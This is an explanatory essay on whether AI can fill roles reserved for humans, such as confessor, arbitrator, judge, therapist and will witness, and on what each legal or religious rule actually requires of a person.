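Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian Orthodox priest who chairs the patriarch's commission on the family, rejected confession to AI in September 2026. He gave several reasons to the news agency TASS at an economic forum in Vladivostok, and different Russian outlets reported them. These were one official's remarks, made before the Synod asked for a church position.

According to REGIONS.RU (2026), his main reason is that the sacrament requires a clergyman. This excludes every machine, however intelligent or kind its replies, but does not settle whether a priest could hear a confession by telephone.

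Nakanune (2026) reports a more theological reason. Lukyanov said that AI is only a model made by people, whereas in confession God acts, and God is not subject to human laws. But people also make the icons, church buildings and priests' books that Orthodox Christians use in worship, so being made by people cannot by itself keep a thing out of a sacrament. Lukyanov would have to add that God has chosen to forgive through priests and not through machines, so his argument would again depend on the requirement of a clergyman. Someone could also reply that a God who is not subject to human laws could act through a machine. A church that believes God established the priesthood would answer that it has no authority to rely on that possibility.

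Lukyanov also said that some matters cannot pass through a digital medium, according to Moskva 24 (2026). If he meant that something is lost in transmission, the objection would apply equally to a human priest on a video call. Vesti quotes his warning that offers of AI confession may come from fraudsters, which is sensible but would not apply to a service that a church ran itself.

Catholic law also excludes machines as confessors, though it doesn't mention AI, because only a priest can absolve. Everyone in the dispute over telephone confession assumed that a priest was on the line. A chatbot could ask better questions and give wiser advice than a tired priest, but it could not absolve the penitent.

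The Vatican note quotes Pope Francis's warning that algorithms that score people on their past behaviour must not exclude "compassion, mercy, forgiveness" or the hope that people can change. The passage concerns social and economic decisions, not the sacrament of confession, so a lenient algorithm might satisfy it and still have no power to absolve anyone.

AI can also make objects used in rites. On 11 October 2026 clergy in Novolukoml, Belarus, blessed an AI-made icon of Carlo Acutis for Catholic use. Vesti reports that Alexander Volkov, an Orthodox priest who heads the Moscow diocese's information commission, responded that churches had no real need for such objects and should preserve a human, personal element. He feared that they might bring something harmful into a sacred space. His objection goes further than Lukyanov's. A rule that only clergy may perform rites would not have excluded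 the icon, because clergy performed the blessing.

### Where clergy are scarce

The strongest argument for religious chatbots is that many people cannot reach anyone better. Popular gurus are hard to meet and may charge for their time, while GitaGPT is free. A Catholic in a remote village may wait months for a priest. The Vatican says AI could be especially useful in education where resources are scarce, and could extend medical care to isolated people.

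The Vatican wants educational AI to work within an existing relationship with a teacher, which people in a village with no priest or catechist may not have. It also warns that leaving patients to deal with a machine could deepen the loneliness of illness. A church could partly meet both concerns by having someone supervise the chatbot remotely and call the people who use it. That would require some staff, but far fewer than putting a resident priest in every village.

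A shortage of clergy is a weaker argument for letting a machine perform rites. If only a priest can absolve, a chatbot that pronounces absolution leaves a villager without a priest no better off, and possibly worse off if the villager believes it worked. The Catholic Church's remedies for people without a priest, such as perfect contrition and marriage before two witnesses alone, do not use a substitute for the priest.

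A chatbot could still help a dying person whom no priest can reach in time. It could explain perfect contrition, suggest a prayer and keep trying to reach a priest or a relative. Many religious leaders already allow chatbots to inform and advise, and in Catholic teaching any forgiveness would come from God without the chatbot absolving anyone.

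## Which legal and public roles have been reserved for humans?

Most religious objections to AI have come from individual leaders, but legislators and courts have begun to make binding rules. Some of these rules require a person to perform the act, as Dutch law required the couple in Zwolle to make their own declaration. Others let a machine prepare the act if a person approves it, and others require only that a person answer for the result. A judge who writes a judgment does all three, but lawyers disagree about whether it is enough for a judge to sign a draft generated by software, approving it and answering for it without writing it.

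### Judges who start from a draft

Under Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act, AI may support judges' decisions, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't impose duties themselves. The binding part of the Act classifies as high-risk any AI system that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law to them, along with tools used in arbitration and other private dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects. This classification imposes obligations such as human oversight but does not ban the systems.

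The Act therefore allows a great deal of automation. The European Commission's published examples include software that reads the file, identifies the relevant law and drafts a judgment, including the reasoning and the decision. Another system drafts small-claims decisions from templates. Both are high-risk, so the Act itself allows courts to use them if they meet its requirements.

The Commission's exceptions suggest which parts of the work it thinks belong to the judge. A tool is exempt from the high-risk rules if it improves the style of a judge's own draft, or if it compares the finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the judge has missed, without suggesting answers. But software that recommends whether a claim is admissible remains high-risk even if court staff review the recommendation. The Commission evidently thinks a suggestion can shape a decision even when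 a person checks it afterwards.

These obligations do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published amendments to the Act on 24 July 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for one group of high-risk systems, including those for courts, now start on 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, also puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It exempts systems for the administration of justice from this arrangement, presumably leaving them to national authorities.

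Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, including one for explicit consent. The word "solely" is the weak point, because the right would mean little if an official could exempt a decision just by clicking to approve it. The official must therefore at least have the authority and time to reach a different result.

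Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that human decision-makers are also fallible, and that the law limits the harm from their mistakes through standard procedures and appeals. This is a good argument for letting people appeal automated decisions, but it does not explain why a human should make the first decision, because a human could hear appeals against decisions made by a machine.

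China's Supreme People's Court took a firmer position in December 2022, telling courts that AI may not decide cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, and they remain responsible for their judgments. This rule is hard to enforce against a judge who treats AI suggestions as references but adopts every one.

### An award built on cases that did not exist

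A dispute in Quebec tested how much of a decision a human must make. The operator of a care facility claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body. Their agreement required them to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and Michel Jeanniot heard the case. In August 2025 he dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement, due within 90 days, had arrived nearly three years after the health body's final refusal.

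In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award. He concluded that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had probably delegated his authority to AI and failed to check the outcome. All the legal authorities that Jeanniot relied on for his own reasoning were fictitious, and several of the citation numbers led to unrelated cases. Sheehan did not find that Jeanniot had reached the wrong result, since a court cannot review the merits of an arbitral award. He also held that enforcing the deadline was compatible with public policy. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

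Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the judgment the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. The law firm reads it as allowing AI to assist a decision but not to drive it.

Two of Sheehan's reasons would apply even if the AI had made no mistakes. The parties had chosen a particular arbitrator and were entitled to his decision. Writing the reasons is also part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who starts from a fluent AI draft may never notice that his first impression was wrong.

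His description of the technology is less convincing. He wrote that computer programs follow programmed logic toward a predetermined result and are therefore unsuitable for decisions that need discretion. This description fits older, rule-based software better than the language models he discusses elsewhere in the judgment.

Sheehan allowed arbitrators to use clerks, research assistants and translators, and to consult colleagues, provided that they remain responsible for the drafting. He also accepted that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point. The health body cited cases in which Canadian immigration officers had used a program called Chinook, but Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions.

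He added that the result might differ on an ordinary appeal, where a court could uphold a decision that contained no legal error even if the process behind it was flawed. This helps explain why he was strict about arbitration. When no court can correct a wrong answer, the parties depend more on the arbitrator they chose having thought about it.

The judgment is weakest where it infers from the false citations that the arbitrator delegated his decision to a chatbot. An arbitrator might decide a case himself and then ask a chatbot for authorities to support his view. Invented cases would prove that he had not checked them, but not that the chatbot had chosen the winner. Sheehan answers that a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider, so the failure to check probably mattered even if he had made the decision himself.

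Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors. An arbitrator who adopted a program's reasoning but checked every citation would leave no similar evidence, and because deliberations are secret, the parties would find it hard to discover this. The Quebec rule may therefore catch careless arbitrators but miss those who delegate competently.

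### When both sides agree to an AI draft

French law on domestic arbitration allows only a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, to be an arbitrator. If the parties name an institution, it may organise the arbitration but not decide it. A program can't be an arbitrator under such a law, but the requirement leaves largely open how much help a human arbitrator may accept.

The American Arbitration Association offers what it calls an AI arbitrator, which it launched on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that need no hearing. AAA-ICDR (2025), the association's announcement, says that it trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. According to Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, it is available only for cases that began after the launch. The process has four main steps:

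1. Both parties agree to use the system. Otherwise the case follows the association's usual procedure.
2. The AI analyses their written submissions, and the parties check whether it has understood them.
3. The AI drafts an award.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs and issues the award.

Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes this as a supervised workflow rather than a robot judge, because the human arbitrator can challenge the draft and remains responsible for the decision. AI does much of the work, but a human approves the award.

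The Quebec parties had agreed to a decision by a person, whereas the association's customers have agreed to an AI draft, so one of Sheehan's reasons does not apply in the customers' case. His point about writing still applies, because an arbitrator who edits a draft has not had to construct the argument. The parties may reasonably accept that in exchange for a quicker decision.

The parties' own check is the best feature of the design, because they know the facts and have every reason to notice a misreading. But they check only whether the AI understood their submissions, which leaves the human arbitrator as the only person who reviews its reasons for deciding who wins.

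The association plans to extend the system to other industries and larger claims. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to manage the risks of using such tools in international arbitration. One risk is that the winner may need to enforce the award in a country whose law requires a human arbitrator. The signature would satisfy a court that only requires a human to issue the award, but it may not be enough if a human must also have decided the case.

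### Speaking for a party, and for the dead

Courts also have to decide who may address them. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to play a video to a New York appeals court. The man in the video was an AI-generated avatar. The presiding judge stopped the video moments after learning this, and Dewald continued the argument himself.

Dewald was arguing his own case and could have submitted the same words in writing, so the judges had no reason to object to the content. They objected to the avatar that spoke the words, and especially to Dewald's failure to tell them it was not a real person. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how judges would respond to an avatar that a litigant disclosed in advance. Judges would still have a practical objection, because they interrupt oral argument with questions, which a recorded avatar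 cannot answer. Dewald could answer them himself, but then the court might as well hear him from the start.

Less than two months later, an Arizona judge sentenced a driver who had shot and killed another driver, Christopher Pelkey, in 2021. At the sentencing, the judge watched an AI video in which a likeness of Pelkey, speaking in an imitation of his voice, forgave his killer. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. The video included a disclosure that it was AI-generated, and the judge praised it.

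The statement was Wales's own, because she had chosen the words and could answer for them. As a relative, she was entitled to address the court. Pelkey had not said any of it, even if she was right about what he would have said. No jury had to decide guilt based on the video, so it did not raise the confrontation problem that an AI-made accuser would raise at trial.

The objection is that the likeness gave the sister's opinion her brother's authority. A judge who hears a sister say "I think he would have forgiven you" learns much the same thing, but is less likely to feel that the victim has spoken. This likeness expressed forgiveness, but another family could just as easily make one that calls for the maximum sentence, and no one could ask the victim whether he agreed.

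### Therapists, teachers and nurses

In August 2025, Illinois decided that therapists should be human, like the respondents in Friis and Riley's survey. Its law bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, so a human must hold the conversation with the patient. AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, and therapists may use AI for administrative work.

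The strongest objection is that the law could remove specialised products while leaving general-purpose chatbots, which have fewer safeguards, available because their developers do not describe them as therapy. People who have no therapist may turn to these chatbots. Supporters can reply that a licensed therapist has training and can lose the licence for harming a client. That is a reason to want someone answerable for each patient, but it does not show that this person must conduct every conversation.

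Illinois also requires a qualified person to teach community college courses but lets instructors use AI as an aid. A college could formally comply by naming an instructor who leaves most of the teaching to a program. As with arbitration, the rule is clearer about who must be in charge than about what that person must do.

Oregon took a narrower approach in 2025 by barring nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using the title "nurse". This protects patients who take the title as a sign of training and professional discipline. The law reserves only the title for humans, so it does not stop a company from offering the same advice through an "AI health assistant".

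### A minister with no legal existence

Albania gave an AI program a title that normally belongs to a person. Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, an AI avatar, in September 2025. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026), he presented it as a minister who would oversee public procurement and make it more transparent. The actor Anila Bisha has gone to court, alleging that the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission.

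A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) objected that Albanian law did not provide for an AI minister and that no independent watchdog could scrutinise how the system worked. Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees concerning Diella. They argued that the decrees had created a new ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or the law.

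The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), it held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. It said it could not review the decrees because they affected only the prime minister and set no general rule, and because the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between branches of government. It also said it could not examine Diella's eligibility for office, because there was no actual office-holder.

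The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the virtual minister, Diella, is a program without legal capacity or rights of its own. In law, Diella is a tool for processing data in public tenders, not a minister. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

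The court therefore accepted much of the critics' argument but rejected their challenge. Since Diella is not a minister, the court could not test whether it was eligible to be one, and the decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The government may keep using the title. Human officials remain legally responsible for tenders, but the court did not specify how closely they must examine Diella's analysis before relying on it.

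### When approval becomes a formality

The table sets out the least that each rule or decision requires of a human.

| Rule or decision | What a human must do |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act on judges | Make the final decision; AI may draft it |
| GDPR, article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies |
| China's 2022 rule on judges | Perform the judging and answer for it |
| Quebec ruling on arbitrators | Perform the reasoning, with limited help |
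| French law on domestic arbitration | Hold the position of arbitrator |
| American Arbitration Association | Approve the award and answer for it |
| New York appeals court | Perform the oral argument, at least where the court has not agreed to an avatar |
| Arizona sentencing | Answer for the words |
| Illinois law on therapy | Perform the therapy and approve the treatment plan |
| Illinois law on community colleges | Perform the teaching; AI may help |
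| Oregon law on nurses | Nothing, if the machine does not use the title |
| Albanian Constitutional Court | Hold the public power and answer for its use |

If a rule requires only human approval, the human may approve everything. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report on human oversight by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes systems that can make decisions "with minimal human involvement". Adding a reviewer does not necessarily change that. People tend to accept automated suggestions, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in two hundred drafts will probably read the next one less carefully. The check may therefore weaken as the system improves and courts and companies become most eager to use the system.

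Such a reviewer may be blamed for errors that he or she had no realistic chance of catching, which is unfair to the reviewer and doesn't help the losing party much. Still, a named human has some value. The losing party in Quebec knew whose award to challenge, and a court could order the parties to appoint someone else. A reviewer who risks public criticism or the loss of a licence also has a reason to read the draft.

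Institutions could test whether reviewers really evaluate the drafts they approve. They could count how often reviewers change a draft, though a low figure might only mean that the drafts are good. It would be better to insert a few drafts with serious errors and see how many the reviewers catch before anyone issues a decision. Courts could also ask judges to record a provisional view before they see the machine's draft, which would restore some of the independent thinking that Sheehan valued. Inserting flawed drafts and recording provisional views would both take some of the time that the software saves.

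## Do the reasons for requiring presence also exclude AI?

Rules that require a human signature concern who acts, while most of the older rulings on telephones and broadcasts concerned where people were when they acted. Whether a ruling against acting from a distance also excludes AI depends on the institution's reason for it. For example, if a priest cannot absolve by telephone, the reason for that rule determines whether it also excludes a chatbot.

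### What would satisfy each reason

The same reasons for requiring presence recur in rulings that otherwise have little in common. Some would be satisfied by a better connection, some require a body in the room, and some require a human being, who can be anywhere.

| Reason | Where it came up | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable perception | Witnesses to the new moon | Better technology |
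| Identity | Wills made by video | Better technology |
| Secrecy | Confession by telephone | Better technology |
| Solemnity | Wills and immigration hearings | Better technology, with a formal procedure |
| Freedom from pressure | Wills and remote testimony | A trustworthy observer nearby |
| Bodily contact | Reisner's "hand on a shoulder" | A nearby body, perhaps a human one |
| Making a community | The minyan and Friday prayer | Human beings, usually nearby |
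| Intention | Parrots and recordings of the Qur'an | A human being, or something else with a mind |
| Authority from an institution | Absolution | A human being with that authority |
| Accountability | The Quebec arbitration | A human being who can answer for the act |
| Fear that exceptions will become the norm | Prayer at home | A limit on who may use the exception |

Secrecy is a reason to exclude certain equipment, whether or not the people are in the same place. In March 2020 some American priests used cellphones to hear confessions from people standing well apart from them. One archdiocese had allowed this if priest and penitent could see each other, according to Catholic News Agency. Catholic Review reports that the bishops' conference ruled it out because of the danger to the seal of confession, even when the phones only amplified the two voices. By the same reasoning, a machine that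 stored what people told it would be unacceptable even inside the confessional, while one that stored nothing might be acceptable.

The fear that exceptions will spread differs from the other reasons because better technology makes it worse. Jonathan Romain, a British Reform rabbi, thought it might be nice for an uncle in Australia to join a family's mourning by Skype. But he expected people who lived much closer to do the same, and he did not want to encourage "a convenient electronic absenteeism". Friedman and colleagues quote his solution, which was to refuse Skype to anyone within driving distance. People would be even more tempted to rely on a machine that was available at any hour.

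### Near or far, human or machine

Location and humanity are separate questions, so there are four cases.

| | In the same place | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A priest in the confessional | A priest on the telephone |
| Machine | A robot in the confessional | A chatbot on a distant server |

The priest on the telephone has the power to absolve but is not physically with the penitent. Neither the robot nor the chatbot has that power, and only the robot is physically with the penitent.

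In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that explains and defends the faith, caused a small scandal by presenting a chatbot of this kind as "Father Justin", an avatar in a priest's collar. America (2024) reported that a professor of English in Kansas got it to claim that a bishop had ordained it and that it could absolve her and marry her. The group removed the collar. According to Religion Unplugged's *What Happens When An AI Avatar Is Given A Priest’s Collar?*, the group's president explained that Justin "never was a real priest". Justin therefore could not absolve anyone, whether or not a priest can give absolution over the internet.

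An arrangement can also split a role between two of the four cases. The Diocese of Springfield, Massachusetts, planned to let nurses anoint hospital patients with oil while a priest who could not come close recited the prayers. It withdrew the plan, and the bishops said in a memo that nobody could delegate the anointing to a doctor or nurse. The Church did not accept the nurse's presence combined with the priest's authority. A robot arm that the priest guided from another building would be harder to classify, because he would control the arm's movements but would be no closer to the patient.

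### From distance to substitution

When an institution excludes a remote participant for failing a condition of the role, its ruling applies to a machine only if the machine fails the same condition.

A rule that participants must be in the same place excludes a chatbot on a distant server but not a robot in the room. Refusing to count the robot as the tenth member of a minyan therefore requires another reason, such as Emden's view that a golem lacks understanding.

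The case for excluding AI is much stronger when the rule requires a human source. Auerbach holds that even a live reader's voice does not count when it is heard through a loudspeaker, so a synthetic voice would not count either, even if the loudspeaker were inside the synagogue.

The American confrontation cases are less clear. The rule that the accuser must stand in front of the accused seems to be about place, so a robot could satisfy its wording and testify. But Scalia expected the meeting to put pressure on a liar, and that reason for the rule does not apply to a robot that cannot feel the pressure.

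Permission to act at a distance does not extend to machines either. Ibn Baz accepted a marriage by telephone but still required two Muslim witnesses, and the Methodist trial of online communion requires an authorised leader.

### A confessor and a witness to a will

For a confessor, authority outweighs everything else on the list. A robot with perfect hearing and perfect secrecy would still lack it.

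Some writers of the old manuals took recognising a familiar voice as a sign of moral presence. They had no need to consider software that can imitate a priest. Recognising a voice now proves less about who is speaking, so a Church that allowed telephone confession would need some way to rule out such imitation.

In a passage that Canon Law Made Easy reprints, the 1906 *Casuist* compared the penitent to a criminal who must present himself before a judge. Courts now hold some hearings with the defendant appearing by video, so the comparison is a weaker argument for requiring physical presence than it was, though it still supports requiring someone with a judge's authority.

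Most adults who gain nothing from a will can witness it, without being ordained or holding an office. Equipment can fulfil most of the purposes of having the witness in the room, and a neighbour is little better than a camera at detecting pressure on the person making the will.

The remaining reason to require a human witness is accountability. A court can ask a witness about something nobody thought to film, such as who else was in the house, and can punish a witness who lies. This is a weaker objection to a machine witness than to a machine judge, because a witness decides nothing and the company that runs the system could answer for its records. A machine could come closer to filling the role of will witness than either of the other two roles. The Law Commission's "reliable system" for electronic wills would do part of the job, though the Commission would keep the human witnesses.

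### A judge who could be in the dock

A trial judge's authority comes from being appointed, and a legislature could in principle change the rules to allow a program to be appointed. The legislature need not believe, as the Catholic Church does about priests, that God has settled who can hold the office. Legal scholars have therefore looked for other reasons to want a human judge.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on the wider system. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right, and proposed instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

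Two of his examples support different conclusions. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective program for finding defective water pipes, under public pressure. The people who took over found far fewer. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, and she was denied housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Flint is a good argument against requiring human decisions everywhere. Taylor's case supports a right to have a person check the result, but better records might have helped her just as much.

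Huq's argument covers only part of a trial judge's work. It concerns decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare decisions. He excluded many matters that now go to trial, and any decision that requires moral judgment. But he was writing about predictive software, and language models can now draft a reasoned judgment, so the technical limits he set are out of date. His exclusion of moral decisions still applies, unless one thinks a machine's moral judgment can be good enough.

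Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, looked for a reason to require human judgment that would still hold as machines improved. They expected the claim that humans catch errors machines miss to "wear thin". They argued that in a democracy, those who judge should also be open to judgment, so that the people in the courtroom could always have been in each other's places. A juror who knows this may think "there but for the grace of God" about the defendant. They thought the legal system would be ready for robot judges when it also had robot defendants.

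This reason excludes machines but doesn't require anyone to be in the room. The police can arrest a judge who sits by video as easily as one who sits in court, but nobody can imprison a program in a way that would matter to it. The theory fits jurors better than judges, though, because few judges are likely to be charged with crimes such as burglary.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. If its purpose is to restrain harsh judges, for example, designers could test a program for harshness. This will not persuade anyone who thinks the state owes its citizens judgment by an equal, whatever the results. O'Connor and Scalia disagreed similarly about confrontation.

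In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argued that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. Huq had thought mercy a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. These positions are compatible, since a defendant may have no right to mercy but still have a right to a judge who is capable of it.

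Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further than Huq on the European right in article 22 of the GDPR. He concludes that it has failed at everything people wanted from it, including accuracy and dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency. His conclusion is plausible where a clerk approves hundreds of automated decisions a day, but less so for a criminal trial, where a judge can hear the defendant and has time to think.

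### When the machine improves

Many objections to machines cite something they cannot do, and these objections weaken as machines improve. Emden cited the golem's failure to answer as evidence against it. Until recently people could also say that a machine would never move an audience as a skilled speaker does.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

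In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say and how fast. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of its effect on opinions had faded when the researchers followed up months later. The persuaders were strangers, so the results do not show how AI would compare with a pastor who has known a family for twenty years.

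Being persuasive does not qualify a machine to be a confessor, witness or judge, because persuading people is not the purpose of those roles. But a lack of eloquence or apparent warmth is no longer a good reason to exclude machines. Accountability also becomes more important, because participants in the experiments mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An institution therefore cannot count on listeners to notice a fluent machine's mistakes.

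Holding someone accountable becomes harder as machines grow more independent. Nevins cites the medieval rabbi Nahmanides, who distinguished an ox under a yoke, which is like a tool in a craftsman's hands, from a pack donkey, which walks of its own accord. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, applied this distinction to self-driving vehicles and concluded that users should not be responsible for freak accidents they could not have anticipated.

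On that view, the more independently a machine acts, the less responsible its user is, and the machine cannot be held responsible instead. In a passage reprinted by Scribe Quarterly (2025), Nevins says it would be absurd to whip an autonomous vehicle. He concludes that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. The demand that some person answer for a machine therefore grows stronger as machines improve, even though it becomes harder to object that they are incapable.

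### Are these the real reasons?

A sceptic might suspect that institutions decide first and find their reasons afterwards. Campbell (2010), in *When religion meets new media*, offers a way to investigate this. She studied how Jewish, Muslim and Christian communities deal with new technology, and suggests examining four things:

- the community's history and tradition
- its current values and priorities
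- how it negotiates with the technology, which it may accept, reject or adapt
- how its members then talk about the technology to justify using it

The kosher cell phone, one of Campbell's main examples, is an adaptation. Campbell studies how communities justify their decisions as well as the decisions themselves, which doesn't mean the justifications are insincere. Her framework can explain why a community made its choice, but it can't show whether the community's reasons are good.

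The reasons against telephone confession did come late. Canon Law Made Easy concedes that theologians may not have "bothered to spell it out explicitly" that priest and penitent must meet in person, though they had no need to before the telephone. A better test of a reason than when it was first given is whether people keep to it when they dislike its consequences. Auerbach kept to his even when it ruled out hearing aids. Piacenza's complaint about electrical reproduction does worse on this test, given his own office's advice on amplification.

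Professional self-interest is another reason for suspicion. Clergy and judges both say that only members of their own profession can fill their roles. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to demand human medical judgments, and a California judge who warned that technology could not replace judicial experience. But self-interest explains the exclusion of machines better than the exclusion of distant people, because a priest who could absolve by telephone would keep his exclusive role and travel less.

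People who are ill or live far away lose the most from presence rules. Dorff (2021), in *Concurrence with Rabbis Joshua Heller and David Fine*, would let local rabbis choose among the options for a video minyan, because they know their own congregations. He also thought the law committee should be humble about the technology, because nobody yet understood what it would do to Jewish life. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about meeting remotely, because a congregation that regrets it can go back to meeting in person.

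A machine would be more useful to the sick as a witness than as a priest. A patient in an isolation ward who cannot find two witnesses could leave a valid will if the law accepted a trustworthy recording instead.
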